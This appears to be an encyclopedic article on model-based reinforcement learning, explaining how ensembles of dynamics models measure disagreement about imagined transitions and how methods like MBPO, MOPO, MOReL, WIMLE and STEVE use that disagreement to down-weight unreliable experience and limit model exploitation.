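# Weighting imagined transitions by model disagreement in reinforcement learning

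## Learning a policy from a model's invented experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a dynamics model (also called a world model), a learned function that predicts what the environment will do next, so the agent can practise on invented experience as well as real experience. Training on these predictions tends to produce behaviour that scores well only because of errors in them. One way to reduce this problem is to train several dynamics models on the same task, measure how far their predictions disagree about each piece of invented experience, and give experience with more disagreement a lower confidence weight, so that it counts for less in training.

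### States, rewards and the critic

At each moment the environment is in some state *s*. For a simulated walking robot, the state is a list of joint angles, velocities and positions. The agent takes an action *a*, such as a set of forces at the joints, and the environment returns a next state *s′* and a reward *r*, which is a single number. One transition consists of (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*). The policy is the rule that picks an action given the state, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions.

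The agent's objective is to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the faster route has a slightly higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

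Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. Many agents therefore learn a second function, the critic *Q(s,a)*, which estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The return from any state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the state after it, and this means a single transition is enough to give the critic something to aim at. That number, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, is the Bellman target. Training shrinks the squared gap between estimate and target:

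$$L(Q)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]$$

The average is over transitions from the replay buffer, which stores past experience. The action *a′* is the one the policy picks in *s′*, and *Q̄* is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target from jumping at every update. Part of the target is therefore an estimate. If *r* or *s′* is wrong, the error enters the target, then the critic, and then the targets of every state that leads to the affected one.

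*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic of this kind alongside an actor, the policy network. Each update moves the actor towards actions that the critic values highly. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. In the compact form that *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) uses, the bonus changes *Q̄(s′,a′)* in the target to *Q̄(s′,a′)* − α log π(*a′*|*s′*), where π is the policy and α sets the size of the bonus. SAC can learn from transitions that an older policy collected, and equally well from transitions that a model invented.

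### Model-based policy optimisation

Real interaction is slow and sometimes dangerous. Haarnoja and colleagues noted that agents without a dynamics model can need millions of steps to learn even relatively simple tasks. On a physical machine, every step takes time and causes wear. The idea of supplementing real data with predicted data goes back to Dyna, a 1990 design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that trains the policy on both.

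The best-known modern version is model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). It repeats this loop.

1. The agent acts in the real environment under its current policy and stores each transition in a buffer.
2. Ordinary supervised learning fits an ensemble of dynamics models to that buffer. Each member is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and the reward. Each trains on its own random resample of the data, so the members come out slightly different.
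3. The algorithm draws a real state from the buffer and runs the current policy from there inside the ensemble for *k* steps. At every step it picks one member at random and samples the next state and reward from that member's prediction. The resulting chain of imagined transitions is a rollout, and a rollout that starts from a real state in this way is a branched rollout.
4. The imagined transitions go into a second buffer.
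5. SAC updates the critic and the actor on a mixture of real and imagined transitions, in which the imagined ones usually dominate.

MBPO makes between 20 and 40 policy updates for every real step, more than agents without a model can usually make without becoming unstable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) gives two reasons why the imagined data help. A critic becomes unstable when it trains too often on the same few transitions, and a dynamics model can generate as many new ones as the algorithm needs. The imagined transitions also follow the current policy, whereas much of the data in the real buffer comes from earlier, worse policies.

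On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, MBPO reached after 300,000 real steps the performance that SAC reached after 3 million. This gain does not carry over to every benchmark. On seven of fifteen tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO did no better than an untrained policy. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced these failures to two details. The networks predicted rewards and states on very different numerical scales, which pushed the predicted rewards towards zero, and they predicted the change in state, although predicting the next state directly worked better. With both fixed, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks. The critic's estimates were far too low in these failures, whereas the better-known danger is that they are too high.

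### Why training finds the flattering errors

Suppose an agent has five actions, each truly worth 10, and a dynamics model whose estimates of their values are off by −2, −2, 0, +1 and +3. The errors average zero, so the estimates average 10, the true value. But the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so it expects 13 and gets 10.

Choosing the maximum introduces an upward bias even when the individual estimates are unbiased, and this bias grows with the number of options. If the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the largest of two errors is on average about 0.56, the largest of ten about 1.54, and the largest of a hundred about 2.5. In the example, the agent loses no reward because the actions are equally good. If the action with the +3 error were truly worth 9, however, its estimate of 12 would still beat the other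 four, and the agent would lose a point of real reward every time it chose that action.

Training a policy makes the same kind of choice over a far larger set, every behaviour the network can express. A dynamics model is usually least accurate where it has seen little data, so the largest errors that make a policy look better than it is tend to lie in places the agent has rarely visited. Optimisation moves the policy towards those places. The result is called model exploitation, in which a policy scores well under the dynamics model because of the model's errors and does worse in the environment.

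Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explained that regularisation and validation on held-out data, the usual remedies for overfitting, are too weak here because they protect predictions about states that resemble the training data, but policy optimisation changes which states come up. In their experiment with a single dynamics model on Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, predicted performance rose during each round of policy training while real performance fell. Picking a random ensemble member at every step, as MBPO later did, made it harder for the policy to fit the mistakes of any one network, and results improved as the ensemble grew from one model to twenty.

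In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a dynamics model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. In early runs the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. At the lowest temperature they tried, the agent averaged 2,086 inside the model and 193 in the real game, where random play scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it averaged 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the real game.

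The first pair of numbers is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At that low temperature the model never produced fireballs, whatever the agent did, so a policy could score almost perfectly without learning to exploit the model. The vanishing fireballs are exploitation in the full sense, because the agent's own movements caused the error.

Janner and colleagues looked for model exploitation in MBPO and found little. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, returns inside the model tracked real returns closely, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They put this down to short rollouts, which limit how much the policy can rely on the model's mistakes. So a maximising agent does not always end up with inflated estimates, and the amount of inflation depends on how large the model's errors are in the states the policy can reach.

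The phrase "model exploitation" took some time to settle. In 1996 Schneider, in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, used "exploiting" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean making good use of a model's estimates of its own uncertainty. But the paper already includes an example of the failure, in which a controller had to move a cart quickly without dropping the pole balanced on it, using a model fitted to 50 data points. A plan that treated the model as correct worked from 12 units away but crashed from farther out, because the best path under the model ran far outside the data. A cautious planner that averaged over the model's uncertainty succeeded from 17 units. In 2018 Kurutach and colleagues wrote of policies that exploit regions with too little data, and Ha and Schmidhuber described the same thing as cheating the world model. Janner and colleagues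 discussed it under the heading "model exploitation". According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the set phrase took hold after the work of Ha, Schmidhuber and Janner. That paper also formally defines the term as a model ranking two policies in the opposite order from the environment.

### How errors compound along a rollout

Errors also grow over a rollout, even without maximising, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. A small error at one step therefore gives the next prediction a slightly wrong starting state. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed a model that avoids this chain by predicting the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once.

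How fast the error grows depends on whether the dynamics spread nearby states apart, as in a falling robot, or pull them together, as in a pendulum with a lot of friction. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε and each step multiplies an existing error by at most *L*, the total after *H* steps is at most ε(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*H*−1)). For *L* above 1, this bound grows roughly like ε*L*^*H*/(*L*−1), the rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. With ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1.2, the bound is 0.07 after 5 steps, 0.26 after 10 and 1.87 after 20. With the same ε and *L* = 0.9, it never passes 0.1, however long the rollout.

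Model errors compound even when no policy is being optimised. Janner and colleagues took a fixed sequence of 450 actions that made the real Hopper hop steadily and replayed it a thousand times inside the learned model. The predictions spread out and the regular hopping motion gradually disappeared. Compounding also makes it easier for a policy to exploit the model's errors, because a long rollout can drift into states where the model has no data and its errors are large.

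MBPO's short rollouts are a response to both problems, but the theory behind them is weak. Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the real return for branched rollouts of length *k*. Taken literally, the bound is best at *k* = 0, which means never using the model. They then found that, with more training data, model error rises more slowly as the policy moves away from the one that gathered the data. A version of the bound that uses the model's error under the current policy favours a short rollout if that error is low enough. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) later pointed out that the original derivation lets only one earlier rollout affect the states in the imagined data, when several should. The case for short rollouts therefore rests mainly on experiments. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but a fixed length of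 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies than short ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

### Ignorance and chance

A dynamics model can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. For example, if a robot has never been on its back, nothing in the buffer shows what happens there, and collecting that data would remove the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as the roll of a die. More data improves the model's estimate of the probabilities but doesn't make individual outcomes predictable.

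A model's prediction can be uncertain because the environment is random or because the model lacks data, and only the second lets a policy exploit the model's errors. Randomness that the model describes correctly is part of the task, and an agent that ignored every uncertain transition would never learn to handle it. An ensemble offers a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Each network's predicted variance represents the environment's randomness, while disagreement between the networks' predictions represents lack of data, because networks trained on different resamples are likely to differ where data are scarce.

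### When real data can correct the model

MBPO learns online, so the agent keeps acting in the environment while it trains. If the policy exploits a model error, the agent soon tries the behaviour for real, the buffer records what happened, and the next round of model fitting usually corrects the prediction, as *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. But the agent has to make the mistake in the real world first, and Schneider had in mind factory lines whose managers could not risk much lost production while a controller learned. Fresh data also does not guarantee progress, since the single-model agents that Kurutach and colleagues studied collected new real data every round and were still unstable.

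In offline learning the agent has a fixed record of past transitions and doesn't act until training is over, so no new experience corrects its errors, and each further update can make the same error worse. Offline training in imagination can still succeed when the record is large and varied enough. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent, learned its dynamics model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, started from a policy that imitated the human players, and then improved that policy using only imagined experience. When the record is narrower, held-out data can check the model only in situations the record covers. In other situations the agent needs another sign that a prediction is unreliable, usually the amount of disagreement among the members of the ensemble.

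## Measuring how far the models disagree

An ensemble is informative when its members' predictions agree where the data are sufficient to determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. How closely an ensemble meets this condition depends on what makes its members differ.

### Building an ensemble

The ensemble members usually share an architecture and learn the same task, but each starts from its own random weights and goes through the training data in its own random order. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) relied on these two differences alone, with four members. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) trained seven members and added bootstrap resampling, which draws each member's training data at random with replacement, as MBPO also does. If each resample is as large as the buffer, it contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, so only some members train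 on a given rare transition.

Resampling seems to matter less than the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compared the two on a range of deep learning tasks, and the randomness of training accounted for more of the variation between networks. This helps explain why ensembles can work without resampling.

As in MBPO, most of these networks output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each predicted number, which together define a Gaussian distribution. If the observed value is *y*, maximum-likelihood training minimises

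$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a big error in the first term but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error at that input, so the network learns wide predictions where outcomes vary. This depends on using the right loss. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code of RWM-U, which trains policies for a four-legged robot from recorded data, and found that it minimised the squared error of a value sampled from the prediction. On average that error is (*y* − μ)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero, so the predicted variances collapsed.

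Where the data are dense, all networks that fit them must give nearly the same output, whatever their starting weights. Farther from the data, networks that fit them equally well can give different outputs, depending on their starting weights and the order of the training data. For example, three flexible curves that fit the same points between 0 and 1 will nearly coincide there but may be far apart at 3. However, networks with the same architecture sometimes extrapolate in the same way, so they can agree even far from the data.

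### The formulas in use

Let μ*ᵢ*(*s,a*) be the mean that member *i* of *M* predicts, and μ̄(*s,a*) the average of these means. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, introduced a method called MEEE, which weights imagined transitions by the variance of the members' means:

$$\hat V(s,a)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\mu_i(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2$$

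The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* divides by *M* instead of *M* − 1, which gives a slightly smaller number. MOReL, which treats a state and action as unknown territory when disagreement passes a threshold, uses the largest distance between any two members:

$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\big\|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\big\|_2$$

MOPO, the method of Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracts its measure from the reward. The measure ignores the means and takes the largest standard deviation that any member predicts:

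$$u(s,a)=\max_{i}\big\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\big\|_F$$

Here Σ*ᵢ* holds member *i*'s predicted standard deviations, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Yu and colleagues took the maximum over members rather than the average to be cautious. They acknowledged that the estimate has no theoretical guarantee and justified it by its performance.

The models in WIMLE don't output a variance. Each one takes a state, an action and a random vector *z*, called a latent sample, and returns one possible next state and reward. Several draws of *z* give several possible outcomes. Aghabozorgi and colleagues draw *m* samples from each of *K* members and take the standard deviation over all the results:

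$$\sigma(s,a)=\mathrm{std}_{k,j}\big[g_k(s,a,z_j)\big]$$

They calculate this separately for each state dimension and for the reward, then average.

As a one-dimensional example of the measures based on means, suppose that three members predict 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for the next state. The average is 1.0, the squared differences from it are 0.01, 0 and 0.01, and the standard deviation is √(0.02/3), or about 0.08. If they predict 0, 1 and 5, the average is 2, the squared differences are 4, 1 and 9, and the standard deviation is √(14/3), or about 2.16.

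| Members' predictions | Standard deviation, dividing by 3 | Standard deviation, dividing by 2 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1, 5 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 5 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns rank the cases in the same order, but the gaps between cases depend on the formula. The standard deviation is about 26 times as large in the second row as in the first, and the variance is 700 times as large. Any method that computes a training weight or penalty directly from disagreement will therefore penalize the second row much more heavily if it uses the variance.

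The largest gap between any two members' predictions depends only on the two outermost members, and adding members can widen it but never narrow it. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) varied the ensemble size and found that measures based on a maximum changed considerably, while the standard deviation changed much less. A threshold on the largest gap tuned for MOReL's four members would not carry over to an ensemble of ten.

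### Separating ignorance from chance

The law of total variance splits the squared WIMLE measure into two parts:

$$\sigma^2(s,a)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_z[g_k(s,a,z)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{Var}_z[g_k(s,a,z)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The first part is the difference between members in their average prediction over the random draws. The second is the spread of outcomes within each member, averaged over the members. The same split works for Gaussian members, with the variance of the means as the first part and the average predicted variance as the second.

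Suppose the three members that predicted 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 each also predict a standard deviation of 0.5, because the environment is noisy there. The epistemic variance is 0.0067 and the aleatoric variance is 0.25, so the total standard deviation is 0.51. The members almost agree, since the standard deviation of their predictions is only 0.08, but the total is about six times that, and more data would barely lower it.

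MEEE and MOReL use only the differences between the models' means, which are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. WIMLE's σ combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. So does the ensemble standard deviation that Lu and colleagues recommend, which is computed from the sum of the average predicted variance and the variance of the means. MOPO's measure uses only predicted variances, which in principle describe the environment's randomness, although Yu and colleagues wanted it to capture both kinds of uncertainty.

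The split also depends on the shape of the predicted distribution. When a robot's foot lands, it may grip or slip, and the two outcomes can be far apart. A Gaussian fitted to both puts its mean between them, at a next state that never occurs, and needs a wide variance to cover both. WIMLE trains its models so that they can produce each outcome separately. For every recorded transition, it generates several candidate predictions, typically five to ten, and moves only the closest one toward the recorded outcome.

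Aghabozorgi and colleagues compared these multi-modal models with otherwise identical Gaussian ones on Humanoid-run, in which a simulated human figure learns to run. They tracked the confidence weights, which fall as σ rises. After a short warm-up, the weights from the multi-modal models dropped and then climbed as data accumulated, while those from the Gaussian ensemble stayed nearly flat. The weights would stay flat if a Gaussian had to cover two separate outcomes, because more data cannot narrow it. The comparison covers only one task and doesn't show how closely either measure followed the models' real errors, so the rising weights may not be accurate.

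### Errors that all members share

In the last row of the table, all three members predict 3. If the true next state is 0, disagreement is zero and the error is 3. The reason is visible in an identity that holds for any set of predictions and any true value *y*:

$$\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-y)^2=\frac1M\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2+(\bar\mu-y)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. Disagreement measures only the first term on the right, and the second term is the squared error of their average prediction. If the members predict 3, 3 and 3 and the true value is 0, the identity gives 9 = 0 + 9. If they predict 0, 1 and 5 and the true value is 2, it gives 4.67 = 4.67 + 0, so the members disagree strongly although their average is exactly right.

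Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, divided a trained network's error into three parts, due to the randomness of training, the particular data sample, and the limits of the model class. The third part is the gap between the best model in the class and the best possible prediction. Retraining on the same data changes only the first part, and the second changes only when the data sample does. The third is the same in every run, so it adds nothing to the variance between networks. Huang and colleagues expected it to be negligible for large neural networks, which can approximate almost any function. But even networks that could represent the right function can share an error because of their data, their architecture or the information in their inputs.

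A flaw in the training data can make every member wrong at once. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They found that the original code attached friction to the wrong objects in the simulator, so all the training data show frictionless contact between pusher and block. Nothing in these data would make the members of an ensemble disagree about the effects of friction, and bootstrap resampling cannot help, because every resample also lacks examples of contact with friction.

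Architecture can have a similar effect. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found that independently trained graph neural networks converged on very similar predictions. They traced this to the way these networks, which process data as points and links, repeatedly average information between neighbours. Designers sometimes also limit disagreement by sharing part of the network to save computation. RWM-U's five members share a single network for most of the calculation and separate only at the end, so, as Singh points out, they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. Regularisation, which pushes networks towards simpler functions, can push them all in the same wrong direction. *Position* (2025) shows this on artificial data with almost no noise. A deep ensemble with such a bias gave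 low estimates of epistemic uncertainty and high estimates of randomness, because the networks' predicted variances had absorbed their shared error.

A variable missing from the state can also cause errors that disagreement doesn't reveal. If a robot sometimes carries a load and the state doesn't include the load's weight, every member learns the average effect of the loads in the data. With a much heavier load, they will all be wrong by about the same amount. Khan and Šiljak point out more generally that a model treats the effects of anything missing from its inputs as irreducible noise, even if an observer with better instruments could predict them.

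In their main experiment, Khan and Šiljak trained three ensemble members to predict image features of the Push-T scene one step ahead, then changed the simulated world in the middle of a run. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. After an unexpected shove, the error rose more than elevenfold, but disagreement did not change. A change of lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. Each member received the last three frames, which contained information about the floor, but the members did not use the block's response to earlier pushes when predicting the next step. They were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, which could have made them unusually poor, but Khan and Šiljak found the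 same failure in the fully trained model. They therefore doubt that a more diverse ensemble would fix it.

### How well disagreement tracks true error

Because models can share errors, experiments are needed to show how often disagreement is a good guide. Lu and colleagues tested six measures on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot behaviour. In their first test, they trained an ensemble on data from one policy and checked its predictions on data from other policies.

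The second test covered the transitions that matter most for model exploitation. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the models with no protection against model errors and kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real returns. They ran these policies inside the models, then loaded every imagined state and action into the true simulator to see what would have happened.

For both tests, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each measure and the squared prediction error. The correlation is 1 if sorting transitions by disagreement gives the same order as sorting them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

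| Measure | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance between two means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
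| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The sixth measure, ensemble variance, did about as well as the standard deviation. The two weak measures compare the members' full probability distributions, and Lu and colleagues suspect they are too sensitive to badly estimated variances. The choice among the other measures made little difference. The drop on HalfCheetah from 0.82 to 0.61 is more worrying, because a policy in training produces transitions like those in the second test.

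MOPO's measure did surprisingly well for one that ignores disagreement between means. The simulators are deterministic, so the predicted variances probably reflect how badly each network fits. In an environment with real randomness, a measure that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty would also flag transitions that the model has learned well, and these benchmarks cannot measure how much that would hurt performance.

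Errors in a single rollout tended to come in spikes, after which the predictions often recovered. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well each measure identified the worst errors. A randomly chosen transition from the worst 10% had a higher ensemble standard deviation than a randomly chosen other transition about 90% of the time. The equivalent figure for detecting transitions far from the training data was lower, at 79%. In one Hopper rollout, the model made a large error close to its training data, and elsewhere it predicted accurately far from that data. Disagreement is therefore a better guide to error than to novelty, which suits training because a dynamics model is meant to predict new situations accurately. However, false alarms remain common. For the worst 1% of errors, average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged transitions that belong to that group, was only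 about 0.25.

Disagreement can rank errors well and still understate their size. Singh tested RWM-U's ensemble on 200 seconds of recorded walking and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and error in rollouts of 100 steps. If disagreement also matched the size of the errors, about 68% of them would fall within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% did. The released code starts every member's next step from the ensemble's average prediction, so differences between members cannot build up along the rollout, although the error does. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the share to 33%. Even one step ahead, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied.

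A method that discards the worst tenth of transitions only needs the disagreement to rank them correctly, but one that calculates a weight or penalty from the disagreement also needs its scale to be right. A tuning constant can correct a measure that is always too small by the same factor, but not one whose underestimate grows with every step. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each rollout length brought the share of errors within one standard deviation to about the right level, though large errors were still too frequent. Singh's results come from one robot with one gait, and since Singh trained no policies, they don't show how much the wrong scale harms policy performance.

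The ranking is less reliable in models that work from camera images. These models usually predict a latent state, a compressed description of the image that the network learns. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, the rank correlation between disagreement and the block's true position error was 0.56 one step ahead and fell almost to chance over longer rollouts. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured errors in the latent state and found a correlation of 0.68 when the actions came from a policy suited to the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. Adding a score for closeness to the training data improved the ranking.

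*Biased Dreams* (2026) suggests why long rollouts are difficult. According to Khan and Šiljak's summary, imagined latent states drift back towards familiar regions. The ensemble members' predictions agree there, so disagreement shrinks even as the rollout moves away from what would really have happened. When those regions also have high rewards, the model overestimates the return. Disagreement does not reveal this error because each step looks normal on its own.

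### How the scale of the state affects the measure

A state mixes quantities with different units, but most formulas combine the disagreement in all of them into a single number. If two models differ by 0.1 radians in a joint angle and by 2 radians per second in its velocity, MOReL computes the distance in the state's original units as √(0.1² + 2²), or about 2.00, nearly all of it from the velocity. If the angle has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the data and the velocity has one of 4, dividing each difference by its standard deviation first gives 2 and 0.5. The distance is then about 2.06, nearly all of it from the angle. Although the two distances are almost equal here, the two methods would rank other transitions differently.

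Summing and averaging disagreement also give different results when there are many dimensions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the formula for disagreement sums the squared differences over all dimensions, while the code averages them. One of WIMLE's hardest test robots, a simulated dog, has 223 state dimensions. If the members disagree about only one of them, with a standard deviation of 10, the average standard deviation over the state dimensions and the reward is about 0.04. A single badly predicted joint can make the robot fall but barely raises this average. Disagreement about the reward also has a weight of only 1/224, although the predicted reward directly enters the Bellman target. Normalising the dimensions puts them on a similar scale but doesn't show which ones matter for the task.

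### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Training and running several networks takes time, especially when the dynamics model is large. Li and Chen (2026), in *Puzzle it Out*, avoid the expense by comparing two predictions from one model. Their method, LOGO, trains teams of agents offline in settings such as battles in the video game StarCraft. It first predicts what each agent will observe next and then works out the next state of the whole battle from these partial views. An extra network component predicts the whole state directly. The uncertainty is the distance between the two answers:

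$$u(s,a)=\|\hat s'-s'\|$$

Here *s′* is the state pieced together from the agents' views and *ŝ′* is the direct prediction. On one StarCraft map, LOGO's running time was about a quarter of an ensemble's (0.057 against 0.227), and the savings on two other maps were at least as large. Because the two predictions come from different calculations, they may sometimes disagree when identical networks would make the same mistake. But both are learned from the same recorded data, so a gap in the data can still make both wrong. With only two predictions, the measure also depends heavily on how well the extra component is trained, and a poorly trained one would make accurate predictions look doubtful.

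Measuring how far a new input lies from the training data is another option that takes little computation. Khan and Šiljak point out that this can fail for robots because a slippery floor can look exactly like a dry one. In their tests, the gap between the predicted next frame and the actual one roughly doubled on the slippery floor, so it revealed the problem that disagreement missed. This check can't be used on imagined transitions because it needs a real observation after each step.

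## Turning disagreement into a weight

The simplest way to use an imagined transition's disagreement score is to multiply the transition's loss by a weight that falls as the score rises. The transition stays in the data with its predicted reward and next state unchanged, but the higher its score, the less it influences the critic.

### One training step with weights

Most of the procedure is MBPO's. In WIMLE, Aghabozorgi and colleagues add a weight as follows.

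1. Every 1,000 real steps, the algorithm retrains its seven dynamics models and empties the buffer of imagined transitions.
2. It picks states from the real buffer and starts rollouts of up to eight steps from them. At each step the policy chooses an action, and every model makes four predictions of the next state and reward, which gives 28 in all.
3. The algorithm computes σ, the standard deviation of these predictions, and turns it into the weight *w* = 1/(σ + 1).
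4. One of the 28 predictions becomes the imagined next state and reward. The algorithm stores (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*, *w*) and continues the rollout from *s′*.
5. SAC draws batches of 128 transitions from the real and imagined buffers together and multiplies each transition's loss by its weight. Real transitions have a weight of 1.

With weights, the critic's loss becomes

$$L(Q)=\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(Q(s,a)-(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]$$

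WIMLE's critic actually predicts a whole distribution of returns, but the weight enters its loss in the same way.

Suppose the critic's estimate for an action is 10, and an imagined transition has a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 12. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman target is 12.88 and the squared error is 8.29. If σ is 3, the weight is 0.25, so the loss drops to 2.07 and a plain gradient step moves the estimate a quarter as far towards the same target.

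The algorithm computes the weight when it generates the transition because all 28 predictions are available then. SAC makes ten updates for every real step, so recomputing the disagreement each time it samples a transition would take a lot of computation. A stored weight goes out of date when the models improve, so WIMLE empties the imagined buffer whenever it retrains them.

Each weight reflects disagreement about a single step of a rollout. All seven models start each step from the same imagined state, so the disagreement at step six leaves out any error from the first five steps. This is mostly appropriate for the critic, because a Bellman target concerns a single transition. If the predicted reward and next state are right for that state and action, the transition is good training data, even if a real rollout would have reached a different state by then. Aghabozorgi and colleagues expect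 later steps to get lower weights anyway, since disagreement usually grows as a rollout moves away from the data.

### Weighting the critic and weighting the actor

SAC also has an actor loss, and methods differ on whether to weight it. MEEE (Yao et al., 2021) multiplies the actor and critic losses by the same weight. WIMLE's equations define a weighted loss only for the critic, but its pseudocode allows the weight to multiply any reinforcement learning loss.

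Weighting the critic's loss is clearly justified, because its target includes the uncertain reward and next state. The actor's loss doesn't use the stored action, reward or next state. For a stored state *s*, the policy proposes a new action *a*, and the loss is α log π(*a*|*s*) − *Q*(*s,a*). MEEE still scales this loss by the models' disagreement about the stored action. If they disagree about that action, the actor gets a low weight in that state even when they agree about the action the policy now prefers.

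The weight can help the actor indirectly. Where the models disagree about most actions, the critic has learned from poor targets, so the actor should follow the critic's values cautiously. Similarly, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* that randomness in the environment affects the critic directly through its loss, but affects the actor only through the critic.

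### Inverse variance and STEVE

The fixed weight formulas come from a statistical rule for combining measurements. Suppose two thermometers are right on average, but one's readings have a variance of 1 and the other's have a variance of 4. A plain average of the two has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better thermometer alone. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, the lowest possible for a weighted average. In general, the best weights for independent, unbiased measurements are proportional to one over their variances.

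*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) applied this rule to the critic's targets. Its method, STEVE, starts from a real transition and estimates the value of the next state. The ordinary Bellman target takes that value directly from the critic. Alternatively, the dynamics model can predict a few more steps, and the target can add up the predicted rewards and use the critic only for the final state. A longer rollout relies less on the critic and more on the model.

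An earlier method used one fixed rollout length for all transitions, and its designers had to tune that length for each task. They used 10 steps on HalfCheetah but only 3 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. STEVE instead computes a target for every length from 0 to *H*. It has ensembles of *M* dynamics models, *N* reward functions and *L* critics, so each length gives *M* × *N* × *L* values. If T*ᵢ* is the mean of the values for length *i* and V*ᵢ* is their variance, the final target is

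$$T=\sum_{i=0}^{H}\frac{1/V_i}{\sum_j 1/V_j}\,T_i$$

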